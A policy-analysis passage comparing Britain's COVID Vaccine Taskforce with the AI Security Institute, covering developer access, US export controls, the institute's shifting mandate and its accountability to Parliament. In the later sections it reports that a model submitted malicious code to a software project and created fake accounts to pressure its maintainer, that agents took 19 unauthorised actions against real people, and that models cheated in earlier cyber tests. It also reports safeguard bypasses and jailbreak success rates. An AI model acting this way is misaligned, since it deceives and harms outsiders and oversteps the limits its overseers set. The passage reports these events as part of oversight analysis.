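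The FDA has also found a way to regulate products that keep changing. A company that makes a medical device containing AI can agree with the agency in advance which updates it may make without a new review. This approach works best for narrow systems, whose changes are easier to predict. According to Rost, the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

### What happens after AISI finds a weakness

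At present the developer decides how to respond to AISI's findings. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that the company fixed them all. A regulator could hardly have achieved a better result, but OpenAI was free to ignore the findings.

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an exchange in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 about two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. One peer described Fable as Mythos with guardrails added. Another said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let users obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The second peer asked whether the government would give AISI legal power to delay or prevent such releases.

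The minister neither confirmed nor denied this account of the findings. She said that AISI had tested both models before their launch, and that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. She added that regulators were best placed to judge the risks in their own sectors, but did not promise the new power.

This answer is more convincing for cyber attacks than for weapons. A bank that receives an early warning can repair its systems, and its regulator can require it to. Instructions for making a dangerous substance do not fall within any one sector, and the public can do little to protect itself against them. Sector regulators also act mainly on the organisations that use AI. The MHRA, for example, can stop a company selling an unsafe AI medical device, but not the release of the general-purpose model inside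 it.

According to one peer, the White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access for everyone except US citizens. By the day of the debate, both models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Another peer understood that security flaws had prompted the order and that officials had used export control law because it was the legislation they had. This shows how quickly a government with legal power can act, but it is a poor model for a regulator because the order came after the release, under a law meant for a different purpose, and Britain had no say in it.

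The gap has also drawn criticism outside Parliament. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, concluded in July that AISI had excellent technical skills but no connection to regulatory action, and called for a dedicated regulator. Rost gives AISI the lowest of four ratings for the power to correct or halt an AI system, and gives the FDA's regulation of medical devices the highest. These are one author's ratings, but AISI, unlike the FDA, cannot refuse authorisation or order a recall. In August Britain still had not announced compulsory testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

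A power to block releases would need a threshold as well as a law. AISI has found weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, so a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would have blocked them all. The FDA did not require vaccines to be perfect, and an equivalent rule for AI might require a model's safeguards to withstand attacks by a specialist team for a fixed number of hours, set before testing begins. Nobody yet knows how many hours would deter a real attacker, but AISI is well placed to research this.

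## Getting access to models without the power to buy or compel

Developers can refuse to let AISI test their models, and they can ignore its findings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this. The Vaccine Taskforce could not force companies to deal with it either, but it had much more to bargain with.

### Why the vaccine companies wanted a deal

In 2020 vaccine companies needed governments at almost every stage. Many wanted money for factories before their trials had finished. They needed a regulator's approval to supply the product, and they needed a buyer, which for the first COVID-19 vaccines was nearly always a government. The MHRA could insist on seeing trial data because a company that withheld it would not have been able to sell its vaccine.

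Even so, Britain could not dictate terms, because vaccines were scarce and other countries wanted them too. That is partly why ministers accepted open-ended indemnities in most of the early contracts.

The government of the country where a vaccine was made could also block its export, even if the buyer had a contract. In January 2021 the European Union began requiring companies to get permission to export COVID-19 vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to stop about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia. Britain was less exposed because Oxford Biomedica was making the same vaccine in Oxford. Britain has no such protection in frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American and the US government can stop them from sharing a model.

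### What an evaluator can offer

AISI can offer a developer technical help, as it did when it found weaknesses that OpenAI fixed before releasing GPT-5. It can also draw on the security services' knowledge of real attackers, which a private company cannot easily obtain.

A government test also gives a company credibility. In April 2026 AISI reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic was then limiting the model to selected partners, and the result presumably made that caution look justified.

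Companies may also cooperate to avoid regulation, since a developer that volunteers for testing can argue that a law is unnecessary. But they have this incentive only while a law seems likely, and nearly three years after the Bletchley summit, Britain still had not announced compulsory testing.

These benefits are worth less to a developer if someone else already provides them. Suppose AISI would find 80% of a model's serious weaknesses. If an American team working independently has already found 80% of them, AISI's test adds only 16 percentage points. If the two teams use similar methods, it adds even less. The developer has to weigh this gain against the engineers' time, a possible delay, the risk of a leak and the chance of an embarrassing report. AISI's best argument for access is that it is very good at testing models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has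 more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

AISI also cannot bargain by threatening to withhold its help. The Vaccine Taskforce could turn down one company and buy from another, but if AISI refused to tell a developer about a dangerous flaw, the public would suffer too.

### How early access works in practice

The detailed terms of AISI's access are mostly not public, but individual cases show that developers normally keep the model on their own computers and give testers a connection to a nearly finished version. If the developer also provides a version with fewer safeguards, testers can see what the model could do if someone broke its safeguards.

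Even AISI's quick automated tests take at least a week. A developer that supplies its model a few days before launch has technically given early access, but left time to check little more than the most urgent risks. The results may also not describe the product customers receive if the company changes the safeguards after the test.

Confidentiality protects the developer's trade secrets and launch plans, and keeps instructions for doing harm from being published. It can also give a company control over what evaluators report. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this, which at least let readers take it into account.

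AISI has published some very unflattering findings about its partners' models. In October, AISI (2026) explained how Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project during one of the institute's tests in July, and had created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic did its own analysis of the incident. This arrangement is good because readers can compare the two accounts and neither organisation has to approve the other's. But the incident was serious and involved outsiders, so it would have been hard to keep quiet. The case is weaker evidence of who decides what to publish after a routine test.

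### What happened to the promises of 2023

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised "early or priority access" without specifying how early the access would be, how long it would last or whether testers could see a version without safeguards. At Bletchley that November, several governments and leading developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing models both before and after release, but the agreement was not legally binding.

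In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let AISI test a model before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through a separate process in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Access improved later that year with the first joint British and American tests, and AISI went on to test dozens of models. So the companies largely kept their promises, though about a year late. The voluntary system then worked reasonably well until the American government took a closer interest in who could use the models.

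### The interruptions of 2026

Three different decisions interrupted or threatened AISI's access in 2026. The American government made two of them, and Anthropic made the other.

| Date | Who decided | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Withdrew the order on 30 June |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI | Gave no public reason |
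| Reported 24 September | White House | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them | Reportedly reversed by 11 October |

In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

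Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. AISI has found gaps in every leading model, which supports the company's claim about releases.

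British officials spent the weekend asking for an exemption. Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days.

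On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and four days later it lifted all the controls. Coleman and Lawrence write that the order had cut off AISI as well as ordinary users. AISI apparently had access again by July, when the model misbehaved in the institute's tests.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given AISI the model before the launch, although similar American organisations had received it. According to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

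At that point it could have been one company's decision about one model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only a week earlier, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But Ruberry reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed frontier models.

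On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

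If so, the policy may explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company had said it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to international partners, but it has not publicly confirmed that the policy was the reason. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra does not rule out such a policy, because American officials may have tested that model first.

The request was for a delay, which can be as bad as a refusal. Under an executive order of 2 June, the American government asks developers to submit models 30 days before general release. If its testers use all 30 days, AISI cannot begin until launch day. If they finish in ten, AISI has 20 days left, which is enough for its automated tests and some manual work. Britain would lose much less if the two governments tested at the same time.

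The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. He had reportedly lobbied for the change.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count the interruption as 17 days, from the Politico report to The Telegraph's. It probably lasted longer, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test 40 days before The Telegraph's report. The White House also only permitted developers to share their models and did not require them to. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about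 the permanence of any outcome".

### The American and European alternatives

The American system is formally voluntary. In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, having already updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* notes that the government also promised in the June executive order not to turn voluntary testing into a licensing system.

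Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next models, and the company agreed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). CNBC's sources later said that officials were deciding which organisations could use the two companies' most advanced models, though the White House still called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A developer has a strong reason to volunteer when the Commerce Department has just shut down a rival's products.

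This leverage gets American testers access to models, but it has a weak legal basis. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls when the department acted as if it already had that power, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

The government also finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The review covers only "closed" models, which the public cannot download (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026). Because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether a decision against the company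 was about safety.

The European Union has the clearest legal power to demand access to models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model.

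But the Act is weakest before a model's launch, the stage that matters most to AISI. It mainly covers models that companies have placed on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing they do before that. The Commission can therefore examine a model that Europeans already use, but has much less basis for demanding access to an unreleased one. A model supplied only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, may fall outside the Act altogether.

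Negotiation still mattered after the powers took effect. In September the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not have access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the Commission and lacks its enforcement powers, so this does not show that the Act has failed.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, backed by export controls and other federal pressure | AI Act |
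| Testing before release | Common, but not guaranteed | Requested 30 days ahead | Little legal basis |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty | May lose freedom to release the model | Fine or restrictions on sale |
| Main weakness | Washington can interrupt it | Unpublished rules and doubtful legal authority | Power comes mostly after release |

### Would a legal right have kept AISI's access?

Several people have called for Britain to replace voluntary cooperation by AI developers with legal requirements. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing and could set conditions for their release, according to MLex. In September the chair of Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on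 AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

A British law would not have helped in June. Anthropic could not have given AISI the models without breaking an American order, and Britain's usual penalty, keeping a product off the market, would have had no effect because the product was already unavailable.

A law requiring companies to give Britain access to models on sale there would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations. A law covering every model from any company with British customers would have included it, but Washington would probably have objected. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It could therefore see British testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

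A legal right to access models would have been most useful against the White House's request in late September. Since it was reportedly a request rather than an order, OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law required them to share any model they planned to sell in Britain. The White House might then have issued an order, as the Commerce Department had done in June, but it would have needed a legal basis that it could defend in public. The right would also have helped in early 2024, when the companies were slow to keep their promises even though Washington was not stopping them from doing so.

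Critics reply that Britain could not enforce such a law against foreign companies. They are partly right, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Britain. If Britain provided 4% of a developer's sales, losing the British market would cost the developer more each year than the largest European fine, which is 3% of turnover. However, ministers would hesitate to shut a developer out because British hospitals, banks and security teams would lose its model, so a fine would be easier to impose and a more believable threat.

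Compulsion could also damage cooperation. Even if a law required a company to provide a working connection to its model for three weeks, it could not easily make engineers volunteer that the model behaves oddly in a certain setting, or help testers get the best performance from it. If lawyers had to approve every conversation, AISI might get access to more models but learn less about each one.

Medicines regulation suggests that compulsion and cooperation can coexist. Vaccine companies took part in the MHRA's rolling reviews because they needed its approval and wanted it quickly. The MHRA could reward a helpful company with an early decision, but an AI tester with a right to test models and no role in approving their release could offer only a shorter test.

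The best design would probably keep the voluntary arrangements and add a legal power to compel access when they fail. A separate regulator could hold this power, much as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, so that AISI's scientists would not have to threaten the engineers they work with. The law should state how long a test may last, protect trade secrets and let AISI publish its main conclusion without the developer's approval. It should also require the regulator to report each refusal publicly, since a company may care more about the publicity than about a fine.

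### Bargaining with Washington

No British law can fix the cause of the June interruption. Parliament's science committee similarly warned in July that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

Coleman and Lawrence propose "compute for access" deals, in which Britain would offer American companies good terms for building data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models. The companies are short of sites and electricity, so Britain would be offering something they need. The terms would have to be generous, though. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because it takes ten months longer to connect to the grid.

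A data centre would also protect Britain less than Oxford Biomedica's vaccine plant did, because an American company would still have to obey an American order about a model running in Britain. Coleman and Lawrence hope, more modestly, that companies with investments in Britain would lobby Washington on Britain's behalf.

The British government wants AI models for public services, and it could also refuse to buy from any developer that does not let AISI test its models before release. These contracts are small compared with the companies' total sales, but they are prestigious, and the government could add the condition without a new law. It would need to make exceptions for urgent security work, where going without the best model could do more harm than using one that AISI had not tested.

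A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would let Britain deal directly with the American government, whose export controls caused the problem. Britain could ask for AISI to test models at the same time as American officials, and for an exemption from future export controls, in exchange for sharing AISI's results before publication. Britain should get the terms in writing, because the Commerce Department imposed, eased and withdrew its June controls within 18 days.

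## What happens when a taskforce becomes permanent

British ministers closed the Vaccine Taskforce after about two and a half years and divided its work between other organisations. They turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into an institute after only a few months, keeping the same chair and team.

### Where the vaccine work went

In June 2022 the health secretary announced that the taskforce would merge into the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Markson (2022) reports in *Vaccine Taskforce to become part of UK Health Security Agency* that its staff would join a new directorate, and the government promised that this would preserve the unit's "innovative approaches, skills and operating model". The Office for Life Sciences, which now belongs jointly to the health and science departments, took over the work on making vaccines in Britain. The handover took effect that October, although the Office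 for Life Sciences' *Vaccine Onshoring Programme Monitoring Report 2022/23* (2025) dates the taskforce's closure to September.

Buying vaccines was the most routine part of the taskforce's work, and it continued without visible trouble after the transfer. A booster campaign was under way at the time, and everyone over 50 could still get a COVID-19 vaccine that winter.

UKHSA inherited some of the emergency's risks. In its first fortnight, a private laboratory that the government had hired to cope with peak demand was giving infected people negative test results. UKHSA's chief executive, Dame Jenny Harries, told a joint hearing of the Commons science and health committees in November 2022 that the agency stopped sending samples there the day after it found the fault. The agency then overhauled how it managed contracts.

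Kate Bingham thought the taskforce's expertise was disappearing even before it closed. *Government 'shouldn’t be scrambling' for external hires, Kate Bingham says* (Markson, 2022) reports that she complained about the job advert for the director of the new vaccine unit. She took the advert as proof that the government had not learned to recruit people with scientific and commercial knowledge. She said she would not return to her old role if asked, because the government should already have such people on its staff.

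That November she went further, saying that Britain had "lost its leadership" on vaccines and now trailed the European Union in preparing for an outbreak (Woodcock, 2022, *Former Covid vaccine tsar warns UK ‘dismantling’ systems for fighting future pandemics*). She also had a concern separate from the closure, that joining a Pacific trade bloc would harm British vaccine production by changing the rules on intellectual property.

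Sir John Bell, who had advised the taskforce in its early days, told the joint hearing that UKHSA was far more capable than its predecessor, Public Health England, had been before the pandemic, and he praised its tracking of new variants. But he agreed with Bingham that the government was returning to its old habits, calling it an "absolutely dramatic reversion". His examples were clinical trials and health data, not buying vaccines. In response to similar concerns, Harries said that UKHSA was maintaining its relationships with drug companies and now had a centre for developing and evaluating vaccines.

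The clearest loss was the register of people willing to join vaccine trials. Sir Bernard Jenkin, then an MP, wrote in *All governments can learn lessons from the UK’s COVID Vaccines Task Force* that 94% of them were also willing to take part in other trials, but that the government let the register lapse. (He is less reliable on the closure itself, since he wrote that the taskforce disbanded as soon as Bingham left, which is wrong by nearly two years.) As Bell understood it, the problem was consent, because it was unclear whether volunteers for vaccine studies had agreed to anything else. He thought most would have said yes if officials had asked them. A broader consent form in 2020 might have avoided the problem, but a unit racing to find a vaccine has little reason to consider how its records could be used three years later.

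The manufacturing programme also slowed. The Office for Life Sciences had £429.5 million to strengthen vaccine development, factories and supply chains, but had legally committed only about £94.5 million, or 22%, according to its first monitoring report. By contrast, the taskforce had signed contracts worth £2.9 billion in its first eight months. Slower spending can be sensible when there is no emergency, as the second payment for the Oxfordshire vaccine centre showed. *Mission Possible* (2023) reported that the centre had been "sold and mothballed" by October 2023, so Catalent's plans for it had evidently not got far.

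*Mission Possible* also pointed out the irony that the government had replaced the taskforce with a "more insular, civil servant dominated alternative" while copying the original for new programmes on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction.

Bingham and UKHSA were mostly talking about different abilities. UKHSA could buy known vaccines from known companies, which competent officials can do if they have a budget. Bingham cared more about whether Britain could identify which unproven vaccines would succeed, and nobody can test that fully until the next pandemic. If she is right, the government kept the ability to buy vaccines, which was the easiest part of the taskforce to rebuild, but lost the ability to choose among unproven ones, which was the hardest.

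### What the AI institute kept and what it built

AI testing avoided this problem at first because the team stayed together. When Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair and the researchers carried on with the same work. The government did not move them into a new directorate or advertise for a different kind of director.

The institute also kept most of the taskforce's unusual advantages. It could still publish quickly, as it did with its April 2026 findings on Mythos, and it gained an exemption from some hiring rules. Three prime ministers from two parties have supported it, and its funding has grown. Political support is the least secure of these advantages, because an institute with no legal standing can lose it whenever a new minister takes office.

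Some of the AI Security Institute's most durable work is software. Other countries' evaluators use Inspect, its testing framework, and in 2026 the institute added an engineering guide and a tool called Transect. An AI agent may take thousands of steps during a test, and the institute built Transect to help evaluators follow the record of those steps, find the parts that need close reading and check their conclusions against it. Anyone can use these tools, so they would remain available even if a minister closed the institute.

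The institute has tested many more models than it has written about in detail. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted 22 models, which the institute did not name, but only two detailed public evaluations. The institute has since tested more than 30 models. Across the 22, testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get round safeguards or make a model do something illicit, and had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an even chance of succeeding at least once, so safeguards that look strong against one attempt may not stop someone who keeps trying.

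Publishing that kind of total protects the companies' confidentiality, but it does not help a hospital or bank choose between two models. The AI Security Institute has been more open about research that does not depend on early access. For example, it compared open models, which no company could have stopped it from testing, with the leading closed ones. It found that recent open models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This helps governments estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes freely available.

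Its study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, is another example. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations about politics with almost 77,000 people. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A taskforce preparing for a summit could hardly have run an experiment that large, so the study is good evidence that permanence has benefits beyond continuing the same tests.

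### No founding law and a changing job

Parliament has never passed a law creating the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced it, and they can rename it, merge it, give it a different job or close it without a vote. By contrast, the 2022 Act that created the research funder ARIA bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to make the institute more independent by turning it into an arm's-length body, which operates separately from a minister's department. Two years later it was still part of central government, and ministers had changed its job several times in between.

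| Date | Job |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Help Britain build and adopt safe foundation models |
| November 2023 | Research the safety and security of advanced AI, and inform policy |
| February 2025 | Concentrate on security, including weapons, cyber attacks and crime |
| October 2026 | Also help developers agree on best practice |

The original £100 million (first row) was partly for adoption and for British capabilities in foundation models, and the emphasis on safety research came later. When the institute opened, the UK government said its scope included both safety and security. Kyle dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025 and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. He announced this on the same day as the government's agreement with Anthropic.

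The institute's work has changed less than its name. It still studies whether models behave as people intend, which most researchers would call safety, and funds outside research on the same problem. Dropping bias as a subject probably affected its choice of research more than the new name did, although the public record does not show what it would otherwise have studied.

The latest addition, which could matter more, came in October 2026, when the AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on practices that might later inform formal technical standards. The offer followed a commitment by the prime minister at the United Nations, and the institute stressed that it was not trying to impose requirements. Even so, helping to write a standard differs from measuring a model, because developers will want a say in any standard that might later bind them. An institute that needs their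 agreement may find it harder to criticise them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to widen the institute's job again, by having it help British firms that sell independent checks on AI systems. The government thinks this market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would set the requirements for the most sensitive work, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that this would need a deliberate political decision. The plan would use the institute's expertise well and make it less dependent on early access, but it would also give the institute an interest in the commercial success of firms whose competence it is supposed to judge.

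A law could fix the institute's main purpose and leave the details to its scientists. That would slow down both good and bad changes. The 2025 change might have needed months of debate, and so might a shift towards an unexpected danger. Requiring ministers to explain a change to Parliament before it took effect would preserve more flexibility but offer less protection.

### Moving next to the prime minister

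On 24 July 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced that responsibility for the institute would move from the science department to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also includes the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office, the taskforce will direct the government's AI strategy, encourage the use of AI across public services and pursue economic growth. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the science department.

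The new taskforce resembles the Vaccine Taskforce less than the announcement implied. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, as Bingham did. But the unit itself reports to the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Its goals are as broad as a department's, and the announcement gave no date for it to close. The announcement also credited Vallance's leadership of the Vaccine Taskforce with "delivering the UK's vaccination programme", which was the job of the health department and the NHS.

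Several people link the taskforce to the institute. Ollie Ilott, who once directed the Frontier AI Taskforce, now leads the new one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung has a post in each. Before the move, she was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer, so the two kinds of work already overlapped. When she gave up both jobs, Narayan thanked her for building the institute and helping to establish AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants companies to build data centres. Cabinet Office plans for a new adviser to the prime minister give ministers a chance to separate the roles.

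The argument for the move is that it gives the institute more influence. A warning about cyber attacks may concern banks, hospitals and the intelligence services, and an office at the centre of government can bring them together faster than a single department can. Narayan attends Cabinet, and the move may have helped the institute recover its early access to American models and win extra money in October. But Britain would have had good reason to seek the access and the money even if the institute had not moved.

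The danger is that the taskforce needs the companies whose models the institute tests, because it wants them to supply public services and build data centres in Britain. Suppose ministers are about to announce that hospitals will use a new model, and the institute finds that its safeguards are weak. Narayan could postpone the announcement, which would be a benefit of having both units under one roof. He could also ask the institute to postpone its report. No founding law protects the institute's right to publish, and outsiders might never hear about the request.

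The US Atomic Energy Commission also had this problem. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the jobs between two agencies because critics no longer trusted it to do both. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Security Institute does not license anything. A conflict is less damaging in one way, since a compromised institute could not approve a dangerous product. But the institute has little to offer except its credibility, so suspicion of interference could do it more harm.

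There is little public sign of interference so far. Since the announcement, the institute has published an unflattering account of its own testing and of one of Anthropic's models. But only four or five months have passed, and the harder test will come when a bad result threatens something the prime minister has already announced.

### The tests that went wrong

In early August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during its cyber tests in July. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had taken 19 such actions. AISI found that the actions had caused no real-world harm but still called the incident serious.

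The institute had allowed the agents to use the internet so that the tests would resemble a real attack. After the incident it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it promised to make before restarting them:

- tighter control of the agents' access to the internet
- live monitoring while the tests run
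- a fresh look at the design of the tests and the computer systems that contain them

Several of the institute's teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. They also changed how the institute makes decisions about risk during a test. By 1 October, about eight weeks after disclosing the incident, the institute had finished the first phase and could restart most of its testing.

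This was poor prevention. The second promise implies that nobody was watching the tests closely enough, even though they were meant to find out how much damage the agents could do. The models had also cheated in earlier cyber tests, which gave some warning that they might not respect the limits of a task. The AI Security Institute described its incident as one of several in the field.

The response was much better. The institute told the public within weeks, stopped the work most likely to cause another incident, named the changes it would make and later reported that it had made them. In October it published a second analysis, on why the model had behaved as it did. A young organisation protecting its reputation could have waited to admit that it needed changes until they were ready.

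OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. The institute tested the model before its release, but presumably without the riskiest cyber tests. An evaluator with two separate test environments could keep one running while it repaired the other, although both might share the same fault. A permanent body has good reason to pay for a second environment, because developers will keep releasing models while it makes repairs.

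A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses is a better comparison than a unit that buys vaccines. Bell told MPs in 2022 that foot-and-mouth disease had once escaped from a British facility, and smallpox from another. Such laboratories now need licences and inspections, and people not running the experiment check that it is safe. AI testing has no comparable licensing system. The institute's new controls are voluntary, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with them, is also part of the government.

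A start-up inside government tends to have the same few people design a test, run it and decide whether the test is safe. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a wrong score. Once agents can attack strangers, someone outside the testing team should be able to stop a test, even if stopping it delays a report to ministers.

### Answering to Parliament

The institute dealt less well with Parliament that summer. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until September. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He wanted the meeting for an inquiry into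 AI, business and the future of work, and asked for a reply within eight days.

The delay had plausible causes. The institute was dealing with the July incident, an office move and the launch of an Anthropic model that it had not tested in advance. The future of work is also not closely related to its main job, and Parliament was away for most of August. But these do not explain why the institute took almost two months to answer a request, or why it then offered a date that MPs could not use. One badly handled request is not a pattern, but a permanent body should be able to handle an emergency and respond to a parliamentary committee in the same month.

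Bingham's taskforce also faced outside scrutiny early. The National Audit Office began its work in July 2020, while the unit was still negotiating its first deals. Jenkin writes that Bingham found the auditors' questions time-consuming and thought they knew too little about vaccines, and her irritation is understandable. A unit that will close in two years can reasonably ask for some patience, but an institute that has existed for three years and expects to continue has a much weaker case.

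The institute's place in government also makes it harder to question. Civil servants who appear before a select committee speak on behalf of their ministers. If de Zoete gave evidence about a model that the government wanted to use, he would formally be speaking for the minister responsible for using it. Select committees are also usually organised by department. The institute tests AI, belongs to the prime minister's office and answers to Narayan, who has jobs in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so three committees could take an interest in it without any of them watching it closely.

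A founding law could require the institute to report to Parliament every year on which models it tested, which it could not test and what it decided not to publish. A committee could see the sensitive details in private. This would take some staff time, but less than answering separate requests from several committees.

### Evaluation bodies that began inside agencies

The United States, the European Union and Japan created their evaluation bodies inside existing organisations within about ten months of the Frontier AI Taskforce's launch. Comparing Britain's institute with these bodies is a rough way to test whether its strengths and weaknesses come from having started as a taskforce.

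The American body started in November 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that is more than a century old. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Morales, 2026) reports that the president told agencies in September 2026 to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

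The host agency's long history did not give CAISSI much stability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has since run the centre as well. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

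CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the £60 million a year that Britain originally planned for its institute. With the money promised in October, the British budget would be about 12 times CAISSI's.

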